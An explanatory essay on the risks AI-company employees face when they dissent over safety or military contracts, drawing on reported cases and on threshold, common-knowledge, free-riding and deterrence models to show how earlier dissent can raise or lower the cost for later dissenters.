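# Retaliation risk and collective action when AI employees dissent

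## What an employee risks by dissenting, and how others can change that risk

Employees of AI companies sometimes openly criticise their employer over the safety of its products, its military customers or the terms of their own contracts. They risk losing their jobs, their shares in the company or their standing in a small profession. The risk depends partly on whether colleagues have already spoken, how many speak at once, and what the employer did to whoever spoke first. Early dissent may make later dissent safer, but it may also give the employer someone to punish as a warning to others. It isn't clear in advance which effect will be larger.

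### Dissent, whistleblowing and retaliation

Dissent is open disagreement by an employee with what the employer does, whether inside the company or in public. Research on workplace communication uses the word more loosely. Kassing's *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing* (1997) applies it to any expression of disagreement that comes from feeling apart from one's organisation, which would include complaining to a spouse. Alex Turner, a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, spent months of 2026 arguing inside the company against an unrestricted contract with the Pentagon. By his account in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he sent the chief executive a 25-page proposal for better terms and quit in June, after Google had signed a deal that conceded nothing to the objectors. Turner was contesting a policy, which did not require him to expose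 a secret.

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) describes whistleblowing as a sequence in which a member who believes they have evidence decides what to do, and the people in authority then react. The account of Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, would fit that sequence if true. He says he warned repeatedly that the company's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law, and that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on safety to the leadership. He sued in June 2026, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

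Kim alleges retaliation, meaning harm an employer does to someone because that person dissented. The hard part is proving that the dissent caused the harm, which can be small. *Retaliation*, from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, gives the example of a worker who reports a fire hazard and finds a few days later that she alone may no longer swap shifts. OSHA considers an action adverse if it would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern.

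A first mover is the person or small group that dissents visibly before others have. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google over its military work, and that her contract banned her for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, posted the text of the clause the same day. Colleagues then read their own contracts, and some found the same wording, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

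A chilling effect occurs when people who haven't been punished themselves stay silent because they have seen or fear punishment. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), workers who believe that a colleague suffered for raising a concern may keep their own to themselves. The commission suggested that a company might keep paying an employee who alleges retaliation while the claim is investigated, so that other workers aren't discouraged. Another of its definitions, which the Union of Concerned Scientists quoted in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, covers the suppression of a "differing view" as well as of a safety concern, and includes inaction and changes of policy among the possible causes. NDTV reported in *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About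 Risks* that two DeepMind employees who objected to the lifetime clause would speak to The Washington Post only anonymously because they feared what the company might do.

### What dissent can cost

Some idea of the odds comes from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, who drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The whistleblower met retaliation in 57–67% of cases (they give ranges because some cases were unclear). Careers suffered in 43–57%, and in 17–30% they actually improved. These are famous cases, nearly three quarters of them American, and an obscure engineer's odds could be quite different. The possible losses are these:

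- The employer can dismiss the person, or do something milder such as blocking a promotion. Beri and Baker counted unjust dismissals in 20–30% of their cases.
- Dismissal normally stops vesting, the process by which an employee earns granted shares over years of service. Even vested shares may not be safe. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a policy that threatened the stock options of leavers who did not cooperate over exit agreements, until its chief executive backed down in 2024, as recorded in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*.
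- The employer can sue. After that reversal the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton wrote that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", a remark that appears in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.
- Other employers may hear of it. OSHA lists blacklisting, the deliberate obstruction of someone's future employment, among adverse actions.
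- A worker whose right to stay in the country hangs on the job can lose both together. The OSH Law Project's *Retaliation Toolkit* (2024), a guide for workers and their advocates, puts people on temporary work visas among those in the most precarious position.
- Colleagues may turn cold. Social pressure of this kind weighed against reporting in at least 47% of Beri and Baker's cases, and perhaps as many as 77%.

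A simple expression holds these together:

*expected personal cost = p × L + S*

Here *p* is the chance that the employer punishes the dissenter, and *L* is the loss if it does: salary until the next job, unvested shares, legal fees, perhaps a move abroad. *S* is the social harm, which the dissenter suffers even if the employer does nothing. As an invented example, suppose a lone critic has a 50% chance of losing $4 million and would pay $200,000 to avoid her colleagues' coldness. Her expected cost is 0.5 × $4 million + $0.2 million, or $2.2 million. She speaks if the change she might bring about and the relief of having spoken are together worth more than that to her.

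An employee's decision depends on what they believe *p* to be, so a rumour can silence people as effectively as a dismissal. The value of *p* also differs between people. Turner tried to persuade Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to threaten to leave, reasoning that losing him would do Google serious damage. Because *p × L* is an average, it understates the fear of a ruinous loss, and the true deterrent is probably larger for anyone whose savings are mostly in the employer's shares.

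### How earlier dissent can lower the cost

The most direct way others can reduce a dissenter's risk is to join in, which spreads punishment over more people. An employer can dismiss two engineers and keep operating, but dismissing two hundred might stop the work. If it can punish only some of them, each person's chance of punishment falls as more people act, which is what safety in numbers means. Suppose the critic above is one of twenty people who sign a letter, and the employer will dismiss two of them at random. Her *p* drops to 0.1 and her expected cost to $600,000. But an employer need not choose at random, and organisers have less reason to expect this protection than the people who sign last. Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Five of them still worked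 at one of the two companies, and four of those five withheld their names rather than rely on the size of the group to protect them.

Earlier dissent can also reveal existing agreement. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not, so each overestimates how isolated they would be if they spoke up. One public statement may be enough to start correcting this mistake. After Liguori's interview, dozens of DeepMind staff joined an internal discussion of the lifetime clause, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". The discussion let them see who else objected. That should lower *S*, and it may also lower *p* if managers hesitate to punish a widely shared opinion.

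An employee may know that colleagues agree with a criticism and still doubt that it is acceptable to voice it. People who are unsure how to behave tend to copy others, so they are likely to stay silent if no one in their office has ever criticised the company in public. Once several people have done so, criticism starts to look like normal conduct for employees. This change could happen even where everyone knew everyone else's opinion from the start.

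Earlier dissenters can also help later ones, for example by putting them in touch with lawyers and journalists the first dissenter had to find. Beri and Baker note that when a whistleblower goes public, any later retaliation is easier to see, which could deter it. Support can reduce *L* as well as *p*, because a dismissed employee who has another job to go to loses less. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named Kim its president in the week before he filed his suit. A reader applied the same reasoning in a comment on *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's post on the forum LessWrong. The reader urged Turner to show publicly that he was doing fine, guessing that people still inside would be bolder if they knew they would have support after leaving.

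### How it can raise the cost or weaken the motive

An employer that punishes one person loses one employee but warns everyone who hears of it. That warning is more useful to the employer when more people might follow, so having many potential followers can put the first dissenter at greater risk. The employer can send the warning without admitting to retaliation. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation sends a message to the employees who remain. If so, an ambiguous dismissal can raise other people's estimate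 of *p* even when the stated reason is true.

Employers can also tighten the rules. After a leak or a protest, a company might narrow access to documents, close an internal forum or write stricter confidentiality terms. Later dissenters then face a higher *p* or have less information. In the dispute over the lifetime clause, however, Google loosened its terms. An executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against employees who left, and Google dropped the post-employment part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

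Other people's dissent can also weaken an employee's motive to speak up without changing the risk. If hundreds have already signed a letter, one more signature adds little, so an employee who wants the letter to succeed can free ride by letting the others take the risk. Employees may also conclude that speaking up is pointless if earlier dissenters achieved nothing. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was a deterrent in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases.

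### What is different about AI companies

Employees at a bank or a hospital could face all of these risks, but one difference at AI companies is how much of the pay comes in shares. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). Its rival Anthropic listed on the stock exchange on 19 November 2026, and at the offer price its staff held about $232 billion, or an average of roughly $44 million each, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely. As of 30 September, holders of the company's stock options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested and about $46 billion they had yet to earn. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, said that very few people leave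 Anthropic and that staff understand what they would give up by going, as quoted in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

I would not read these sums only as a gag, though.

An employee with millions in shares that she can already sell can survive dismissal more easily than one who lives on a salary, so the deterrent should be strongest for people whose grants are large and mostly unvested. Shares also give colleagues a common financial interest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) treats a rise in the company's market value as a possible collective reward that leads staff to censor themselves. A critic who lowers the share price makes her colleagues poorer, which raises *S*.

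Employees who dissent also have few other places to work. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit and expect whistleblowers to face severe social consequences as a result. Contracts can limit their options further. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some departing employees out of the industry for up to a year.

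Confidentiality duties are also broad. *A Right to Warn* complained that its signers' agreements barred them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Such a clause may deter employees from speaking out even if no court would uphold it. One DeepMind employee doubted that the lifetime ban was enforceable and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate.

Much of the conduct that worries these employees is legal, while most US whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often cannot point to a statute the way a bank clerk who discovers fraud can. Reasonable colleagues may also disagree about whether the danger exists, which makes it easier for an employer to present the critic as mistaken.

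### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show the conditions under which a route would operate, such as how limited an employer's capacity to punish must be before larger numbers make dissenters safer, but not how often real employers meet those conditions. Laboratory experiments can vary one thing at a time, such as whether a participant has an ally or sees someone else punished. They therefore suit the routes that depend on revealed agreement, ideas of normal conduct, and punishment meant as an example, but the stakes are small, and no participant could lose a visa. In field experiments, researchers can tell people how many others plan to join a real protest or petition and then count who turns up. This is the best test of whether numbers encourage people or make them feel unneeded, but the experiments seldom include an employer who can retaliate.

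Surveys and case records give estimates of *p* and *L* from actual workplaces, but people who stayed silent are hard to find. Beri and Baker's sample contains only people who reported, so we cannot tell from it how many colleagues a punishment deterred. Histories of earlier disputes are more useful for studying the slow routes, in which lawyers and sympathetic reporters build up on one side and rules tighten on the other. These changes may take years.

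The events at AI companies are the most relevant evidence but also the hardest to interpret. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori all left Google over its military work in 2026, one in June and two in October. The first departure may have made the later two easier, but three people with the same grievance against the same employer might also have left independently.

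## Models of how one person's dissent affects the next person's choice

If Turner's resignation in June did make Kirsch's and Liguori's easier, then they are people who leave once somebody else has left, and who would otherwise have stayed. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a theory on differences in how many others must act before a person will. He called that number or share the person's threshold. It is the point where the benefits of acting, as that person sees them, start to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter, a sociologist, wrote mostly about riots, in which a larger crowd makes each rioter's arrest less likely. He meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no choice whose benefits or drawbacks depend on how many others make it, including strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, since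 being one of only a few strikers is riskier when your job is insecure.

### How one missing person can stop a protest

Granovetter imagined 100 people milling about in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

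He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with a second person whose threshold was 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to riot first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter supposed that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". The same applies to a company, where staff who stay silent might be content or might be one colleague short of a protest.

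*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. Until everyone has joined, the number of people with thresholds at or below the number already acting must be larger than the number already acting. The altered crowd fails this condition when one person is acting, because only the window-breaker has a threshold of 1 or less. A group where everybody has a threshold of 1 fails it before anyone acts. Each member wants to act and needs just one companion, but no one will start.

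The number of people who join therefore depends heavily on chance. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 that form at random in a large city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, so just over half produce at most one rioter. By the same reasoning, two AI companies could hire from the same pool of graduates and treat them identically, yet one might have a mass protest and the other a single resignation.

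Sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a more natural distribution than even spacing. Granovetter gave his 100 people a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25 and gradually widened it. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. A wider curve contains more people with very low thresholds, who keep the sequence going in its early steps.

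Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko gave each simulated person a small chance of acting too early or holding back too long, with an average error rate of 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, and groups with nobody willing to go first sometimes started acting anyway. Both effects were stronger in larger groups. But people in the simulation could drop out again, while an engineer who signs a public letter on impulse can't easily take it back, and her employer may dismiss her before anyone else joins.

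Whom people watch also matters. Someone with a threshold of 50% stays out of a riot when 48 of 100 people have joined. But if he counts friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48, the crowd looks to him like 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In Granovetter's simulations, friendship had little effect on the altered crowd, where participation rarely went beyond five or ten people. In the original crowd, it usually reduced participation. Under most settings the most common result was a single rioter, compared with 100 without friendships. Employees probably watch their own team more closely than the rest of the company, so a protest could spread through one office without reaching others.

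### Deriving safety in numbers

Granovetter did not ask where thresholds come from. When the cost of acting is a risk of dismissal, a little algebra supplies them. Suppose *n* people sign a letter and the employer will dismiss *k* of them at random. Each dismissal costs the person *L*. A signer's chance of dismissal is *k/n*, so her expected loss is *Lk/n*. Let *b* be what signing is worth to her, whether because it might change the company's policy or because she would feel better for having spoken. She signs if

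*b > Lk/n*, which is the same as *n > Lk/b*.

With *L* = $1,000,000, *k* = 3 and *b* = $10,000, the right-hand side is 300. She breaks even by signing a letter with 300 signers, including herself, and gains if it has more.

| Number of signers | Chance of dismissal | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | $1,000,000 |
| 10 | 30% | $300,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $30,000 |
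| 300 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $3,000 |

In a group of 1,000 employees who all have this same *b*, nobody signs if each expects the others to stay silent, because signing would mean certain dismissal for a benefit worth a hundredth of the loss. If each expects the other 999 to sign, the expected loss is $3,000 and everybody signs. Both outcomes are stable, meaning no single employee gains by changing her mind. A letter with 290 names is unstable because each signer expects to lose about $10,345, a little more than signing is worth to her, and every withdrawal raises the risk for those who remain. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling's main finding about such situations was that the same people can settle into several different outcomes.

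In this model, the employer dismisses three people whether 10 sign or 1,000, so the signers' combined expected loss stays at $3 million. Each new signer takes on a share of that loss and reduces the others' combined share by the same amount. The tipping point is 300 signers because 300 people who each value signing at $10,000 together value it at $3 million.

An additional signer protects colleagues most when few people have signed, which is also when signing is riskiest. The eleventh signer lowers each colleague's expected loss by about $27,000 and takes on an expected loss of $273,000. The 301st signer lowers each colleague's expected loss by about $33.

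If all the signers had the same *b*, 300 of them would have to sign at once. Real employees differ, so they can sign one after another, as in Granovetter's model. A fourth signer with $1 million at stake would have to value signing at more than $750,000, and few people will. The early signers are more likely to be employees with a small *L*, perhaps because their shares have vested or they have already accepted another job. Someone who would lose only $20,000 and values signing at $10,000 needs a letter of more than six people. The first signer must still value signing at more than her entire loss.

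The derivation leaves out the social harm *S*, which must be subtracted from the benefit *b*. If colleagues' coldness costs each signer $5,000, half of *b*, the letter needs 600 signers instead of 300. If it costs each signer $10,000, no number of signers is enough. Colleagues' opinions therefore matter as much as the employer's capacity to punish, and employees may badly misjudge those opinions.

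### What people hide from one another

Preference falsification means stating a view one does not hold to avoid the consequences of stating the true one. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it to explain why some major revolutions took everyone by surprise. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak, so the government appears much safer than it is. A trivial event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead some of these people to join it openly, which makes the opposition look larger still. Kuran told the online magazine Persuasion that such surprises would not happen if people's preferences were visible to everyone.

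An engineer who privately opposes a military contract but applauds it at a staff meeting protects herself. She also adds to the apparent support for the contract, which gives a colleague who also dislikes it more reason to keep quiet. Her applause also misleads her managers, who may continue a policy they would have softened if they had known how many people objected.

If enough people hide their views, the result is pluralistic ignorance, and the gap between actual and supposed opinion can be very wide. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Causes other than fear can also produce this gap. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, a study of 6,119 people, found that 80–90% of Americans underestimated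 how many others supported major climate policies, and few of them could have been afraid of punishment for answering.

People can also overestimate how dissatisfied others are. *The Job Satisfaction Paradox* drew on a 2023 survey in which most American participants were satisfied with their own jobs, yet over half believed that the majority of Americans were not at all satisfied. An organiser at an AI company who is certain that her colleagues all secretly agree with her could be making the same mistake. Revealing colleagues' real views encourages dissent only if they are more critical than they seem.

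Kuran's theory is hard to use for prediction because it depends on preferences nobody can observe. It is also hard to check afterwards. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, points out that Leipzig residents surveyed in late 1990 about their beliefs during the previous year's protests already knew the protests had succeeded. Employees who describe their private doubts after a successful campaign also know how it turned out.

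### Turnout as information

The Leipzig protests are the usual example of hidden opposition becoming visible. After the East German state violently put down a revolt of 500,000 people in June 1953, the country had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. Then, from 25 September 1989, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

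In a threshold model, these growing crowds mattered because they made marching safer. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations that came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She instead interprets them as making public what many people had each privately known in part about how bad the regime was. In her account, the regime ceased to be viable as this information came out, and the demonstrations then slowly died out because there was less left to reveal.

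On this account, signing a letter gives colleagues evidence about the employer and also helps make everyone safer. The strength of that evidence depends on who signs. Colleagues learn little when a researcher who objects to every product launch objects to the next one, but if the head of a testing team signs, they may conclude that she has seen something worrying. The account also implies that repeated signatures from the same people add less and less evidence. When the same 200 people sign a third letter, their colleagues learn almost nothing new, although the signers may be as safe as before.

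Employees also learn from low turnout. If a letter circulates among 5,000 employees and only twelve sign it, readers will lower their estimate of how many colleagues object. They can't tell whether the rest agree with the company or fear it, so an early failure could leave the next organiser worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Why a published list differs from a private poll

Knowing that colleagues agree may still not be enough to make someone act. Chwe describes two co-workers on a packed bus who both hear a friend on the pavement shout to them to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. If they can't see each other, each may stay on the bus, unsure whether the other heard. If one glimpses the other looking up, she knows that he heard, but he may not know that she did. If he doesn't, he will stay on the bus, and so will she. Eye contact would remove all these doubts.

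An event is common knowledge between two people when both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end. Chwe argues that people need common knowledge whenever each wants to act only if others act too. In his email example, recipients on the "cc" line can see who else got the message, while those on the "bcc" line read it without knowing whether anyone else has.

A poll of staff can fail to create common knowledge in several ways. If managers keep the results to themselves, each employee knows only her own answer. If an organiser sends the results to people one by one, everyone may learn that 60% object to a contract without knowing who else has heard. Publishing the figure to the whole company solves that problem, but the figure still measures only opinions, and employees risk nothing by ticking a box anonymously. Lohmann judges that East German opinion polls did almost nothing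 to spread the revolution, because most of the public was unaware of the results.

A published list of names shows who has already accepted the risk. Every employee can see it and knows that the others can see it too. An employee can count the signers, look for people from her own team, and better estimate her chance of being dismissed. She also doesn't have to wonder whether the signers will act on their views, because they already did so by signing.

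Chwe also explains why people in power may prefer to do unpopular things quietly. When the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread in 1977, there were major riots, and afterwards it gradually shrank the loaves instead. Each customer could notice a smaller loaf without knowing how many others had noticed. The lifetime ban on criticism in Google DeepMind contracts was rather similar until Kirsch posted its wording, because it appeared in separate contracts and employees had no particular reason to think their colleagues had read it.

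In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February. The organisers verified the signatures but let signers withhold their names.

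Anonymous signatures of this kind make the size of the group common knowledge but give little cover to the people who use their names. If 200 people sign, 100 of them anonymously, and the employer dismisses three named signers at random, each named signer has a 3% chance of dismissal, compared with 1.5% if all 200 had used their names. A public count can also make the group look weak. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people, so its signers amounted to less than 0.1% of the workforce.

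Common knowledge can also restart the stalled sequence in Granovetter's square. The altered crowd stopped at one rioter because two people each had a threshold of 2. Suppose those two are friends who know each other's thresholds. If they step forward together, each has two companions, the window-breaker and the other friend. With three people rioting, the person with threshold 3 joins, and the sequence runs to 100. Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* concludes more generally that tightly knit groups can form the common knowledge that joint action requires, and that the classic bandwagon models overstate how fragile such action is. This would make six engineers who eat lunch together and trust one another more useful to an organiser than sixty scattered sympathisers, at least at the start.

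### When other people's dissent is a reason to stay out

In all the models above, one person's dissent makes dissent more attractive to the next person. Economists call such acts strategic complements. Acts are strategic substitutes if each is less worthwhile when others do the same, and dissent can easily work this way. If a letter persuades a company to drop a contract, free riders who didn't sign get the same result as those who did, without the risk.

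The economist Mancur Olson set out the general problem in 1965. Lohmann argues that self-interested people will sometimes contribute, and that many social scientists misread Olson as saying they never will, so that any protest needs a special explanation. In Lohmann's example, ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them revolt. Each values its fall at 1 and has a private cost of taking part between 0 and 1. A purely self-interested person joins if this cost is smaller than her chance of being decisive, which is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join. Everyone's expectations are correct in three outcomes: nobody revolts, each person joins with a probability of about 4%, or each person joins with a probability of about 28%.

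The same example shows how dissent can change from complement to substitute. If the revolt needs three people and each of the other nine has a 10% chance of joining, a given person has a 17% chance of being decisive. Her chance peaks at about 31% when theirs is 22%, then falls to 7% when theirs is 50%, because the others will probably manage without her. If the revolt needs eight people, her chance of being decisive rises from almost nothing to 7% as theirs goes from 10% to 50%, and it keeps rising until theirs reaches 78%. Between 22% and 78%, then, a higher chance of the others joining discourages her if three people are enough but encourages her if eight are needed.

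*Protest Puzzles* (Shadmehr, 2021) proves a version of this for large groups. Free riding dominates when a protest has modest aims and needs only a small share of people to join, but the need to coordinate dominates when it needs a large share. Shadmehr suggests this explains the results of a field experiment in Hong Kong, reported in *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019), where people who learned that others were more likely to protest than they had thought became less likely to protest themselves.

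How much one more dissenter adds should depend on the kind of dissent. One employee can leak a document, and a second copy adds little unless someone disputes the first. Refusing to work on a product achieves nothing until too many people refuse for the company to replace them easily. An open letter probably needs a few dozen names before anyone outside the company notices, and after a few hundred, each new name may add little.

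The chance of being decisive is a weak explanation for large protests because it becomes tiny as the group grows. In Shadmehr's model, an employee who has 1,000 colleagues and is evenly torn between signing and not signing has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being decisive. If signing cost her $10,000, she would have to value success at about $10 million to make it worthwhile. Few people would value better contract terms that highly. But Shadmehr shows that people can still participate in very large groups if they also care somewhat about what others gain, and an employee who thinks a product could kill people may well value its cancellation at more than $10 million.

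The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp offers a simpler explanation, that people overrate their own influence. Lohmann, reviewing a book he co-wrote on the East German protests, objected that its survey evidence fits equally well with people judging their influence correctly. She also distrusted answers from people who already knew they had won. Opp replied that the surveys, from 1990, show protesters overestimating their chance of success, and he called her model's assumptions unrealistic. The surveys don't settle the dispute, but an employee who believes her signature might count can decide to sign on that basis, whether or not she is right.

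### Which assumptions decide the direction

The calculation that led to 300 signers held *b* fixed at $10,000 however many people signed. That is reasonable if *b* is mostly the relief of having spoken, which doesn't shrink when colleagues speak too. If *b* is mostly influence over the company, it probably does shrink. Suppose a letter's influence is worth $2 million, split equally among *n* signers. Each signature is then worth $2 million divided by *n*, while its expected cost is $3 million divided by *n*, so signing isn't worthwhile in a group of ten or a group of a thousand. If the influence is worth $4 million, signing is worthwhile in both. A larger group makes signing more attractive if the risk to each person falls faster than the value of her contribution, and less attractive if it falls more slowly.

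Two employees can read the same list of 500 names and react in opposite ways. One has wanted to speak for months and sees that it is now safe, while the other only wanted the contract cancelled and decides that 500 people are enough to achieve that.

The derivation also assumed that the employer would dismiss three people regardless of how many signed. If the employer instead dismissed a fixed share of signers, such as 5%, each signer's expected loss would be $50,000 whether 20 people signed or 2,000, and more signers would not reduce anyone's risk. Alternatively, a company that would dismiss three critics out of ten might dismiss none out of a thousand if it feared bad publicity or a walkout by specialists it couldn't replace. Each signer's risk would then fall faster than the formula implies as more people signed. Employees have to guess how their employer would respond, usually from very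 few past cases.

The assumption that everyone's dissent is equally visible is just as doubtful. Granovetter's rioters can all see one another, but employees often object in team meetings or private messages that most of the company never hears about. If 60 people have objected but an employee with a threshold of 50 knows of only four, an organiser can't expect that employee to join. Employees also differ in how visible they are to the employer. A manager can more easily single out the one signer on a team of eight than one of thirty signers in a department of forty.

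The least realistic assumption is that the employer punishes signers at random. If the employer will dismiss three people and picks the three organisers, each organiser expects to lose the full $1 million and the other signers are safe, whether the list has ten names or ten thousand. Adding names therefore doesn't protect the organisers, and without them there may be no list to join. A conditional pledge, which binds only once a stated number of others have made the same promise, can hide who signed first, but the employer may still find out who asked the others to sign.

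## Models of how an employer punishes and whom outsiders believe

An employer that can choose whom to dismiss may be able to deter dissent without dismissing anyone. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) made a similar argument about crime in *The dynamics of deterrence*. When the authorities can punish only a few offenders, the same population can settle at a high level of offending, where each offender will probably escape punishment, or at a low level, where anyone who offends gets the authorities' full attention. Extra capacity to punish can move a population from the high level to the low one, which reduces both offences and punishments. According to the abstract reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), concentrating the existing capacity on a few people can have the same effect, especially after a warning, and the results may also apply to management.

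*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) gives an example with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs $10 and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of the penalty, an expected cost of $7.50. Al chooses first and knows that Bob will copy him, so both break the rule and one pays the penalty. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al if he breaks the rule, he obeys. Bob would then be the only offender and certain to be punished, so he obeys too.

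An employer that wanted to punish dissent could hardly publish a list of whom it would dismiss first, since the list would be evidence of retaliation. But staff can often guess the order, for instance if they believe that organisers would be dismissed first.

### Ranking ten employees

Suppose ten employees are considering a letter. Each values signing at $150,000 and would lose $1 million if dismissed, and the employer can dismiss only one of them. If it picked a signer at random, no one would have reason to withdraw from a letter with seven or more names, because a one-in-seven chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of about $143,000. All ten could sign, each with an average net gain of $50,000.

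Now suppose the employer ranks the ten and says that the highest-ranked signer will go.

1. The employee ranked first will lose her job if she signs, whatever the others do. She would be giving up $1 million for something worth $150,000, so she doesn't sign.
2. The employee ranked second can work this out. He would then be the highest-ranked signer, so he doesn't sign either.
3. The employee ranked third sees that both people above her will stay out, which puts her in the same position. The reasoning continues down the list to the tenth.

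Nobody signs, so the employer keeps its one dismissal and can threaten the same ten people with it next month. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, proved the equivalent result for taxes. In theory, a government that can audit only one taxpayer can make any number of them pay, if each knows his place in the queue.

The theory assumes that the tenth employee trusts the reasoning of nine other people, which is a demanding assumption. Chassang and colleagues tested the theory online with 800 participants in groups of ten. In each group, two members couldn't pay and the experimenters could audit two. When audits were random, 48% of those able to pay did so. Ranking people raised this only to 54%, although the theory predicted nearly 100%. The share reached 67% when participants could also see how many others had paid and how far up the queue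 this had moved them. An employer could get a similar effect by telling the fifth-ranked employee in private that the four people above her have withdrawn.

Ranking has also had some success outside the laboratory. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024) describes an experiment with 13,432 property taxpayers in Lima, in which small batches of people were threatened, one batch after another, as payments freed up capacity. Using a model, the researchers estimated that this method would raise roughly 10% more revenue from the same number of collection actions. Dissenters may be harder to sway than taxpayers, who don't usually regard paying late as a matter of conscience.

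### What breaks the chain

Suppose the fourth-ranked employee has accepted a job elsewhere and signs. If the employer keeps to its order, it has to use its dismissal on her, so the six people below her can sign safely. The three above her still don't sign, because if one of them did, that person would be dismissed instead of her, so the letter gets seven signatures.

For larger groups, Chassang and colleagues divide the share of people the authorities can punish by the share who won't comply whatever happens. If a company of 1,000 can dismiss 20 people and 5% of its staff will sign regardless, the result is 2% divided by 5%, or 40%. About 20 of the 400 highest-ranked employees will sign anyway and use up all the dismissals, so the other 600 employees are safe from dismissal.

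An employer can preserve its threat of punishment by ignoring people it can't frighten. Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, modelled a government facing protesters, some of whom do not fear punishment. If the government can't recognise the fearless ones, it has to punish them to stop others from imitating them, and it eventually runs out of punishments. If it can recognise them, it can leave them alone and keep its threat for everyone else. An employee who is about to leave therefore protects her colleagues better if the employer doesn't know she is leaving.

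Colleagues can also compensate the target. The first-ranked employee would lose $850,000 overall by signing, and the other nine could cover that by paying about $94,400 each. They would still gain, since each values signing at $150,000. Finding her another job in advance would be cheaper, and if it cut her loss from retaliation below $150,000, she would sign without any payment. Either way, she has to believe before she signs that the help will come. No fund can fully replace a visa or a research career.

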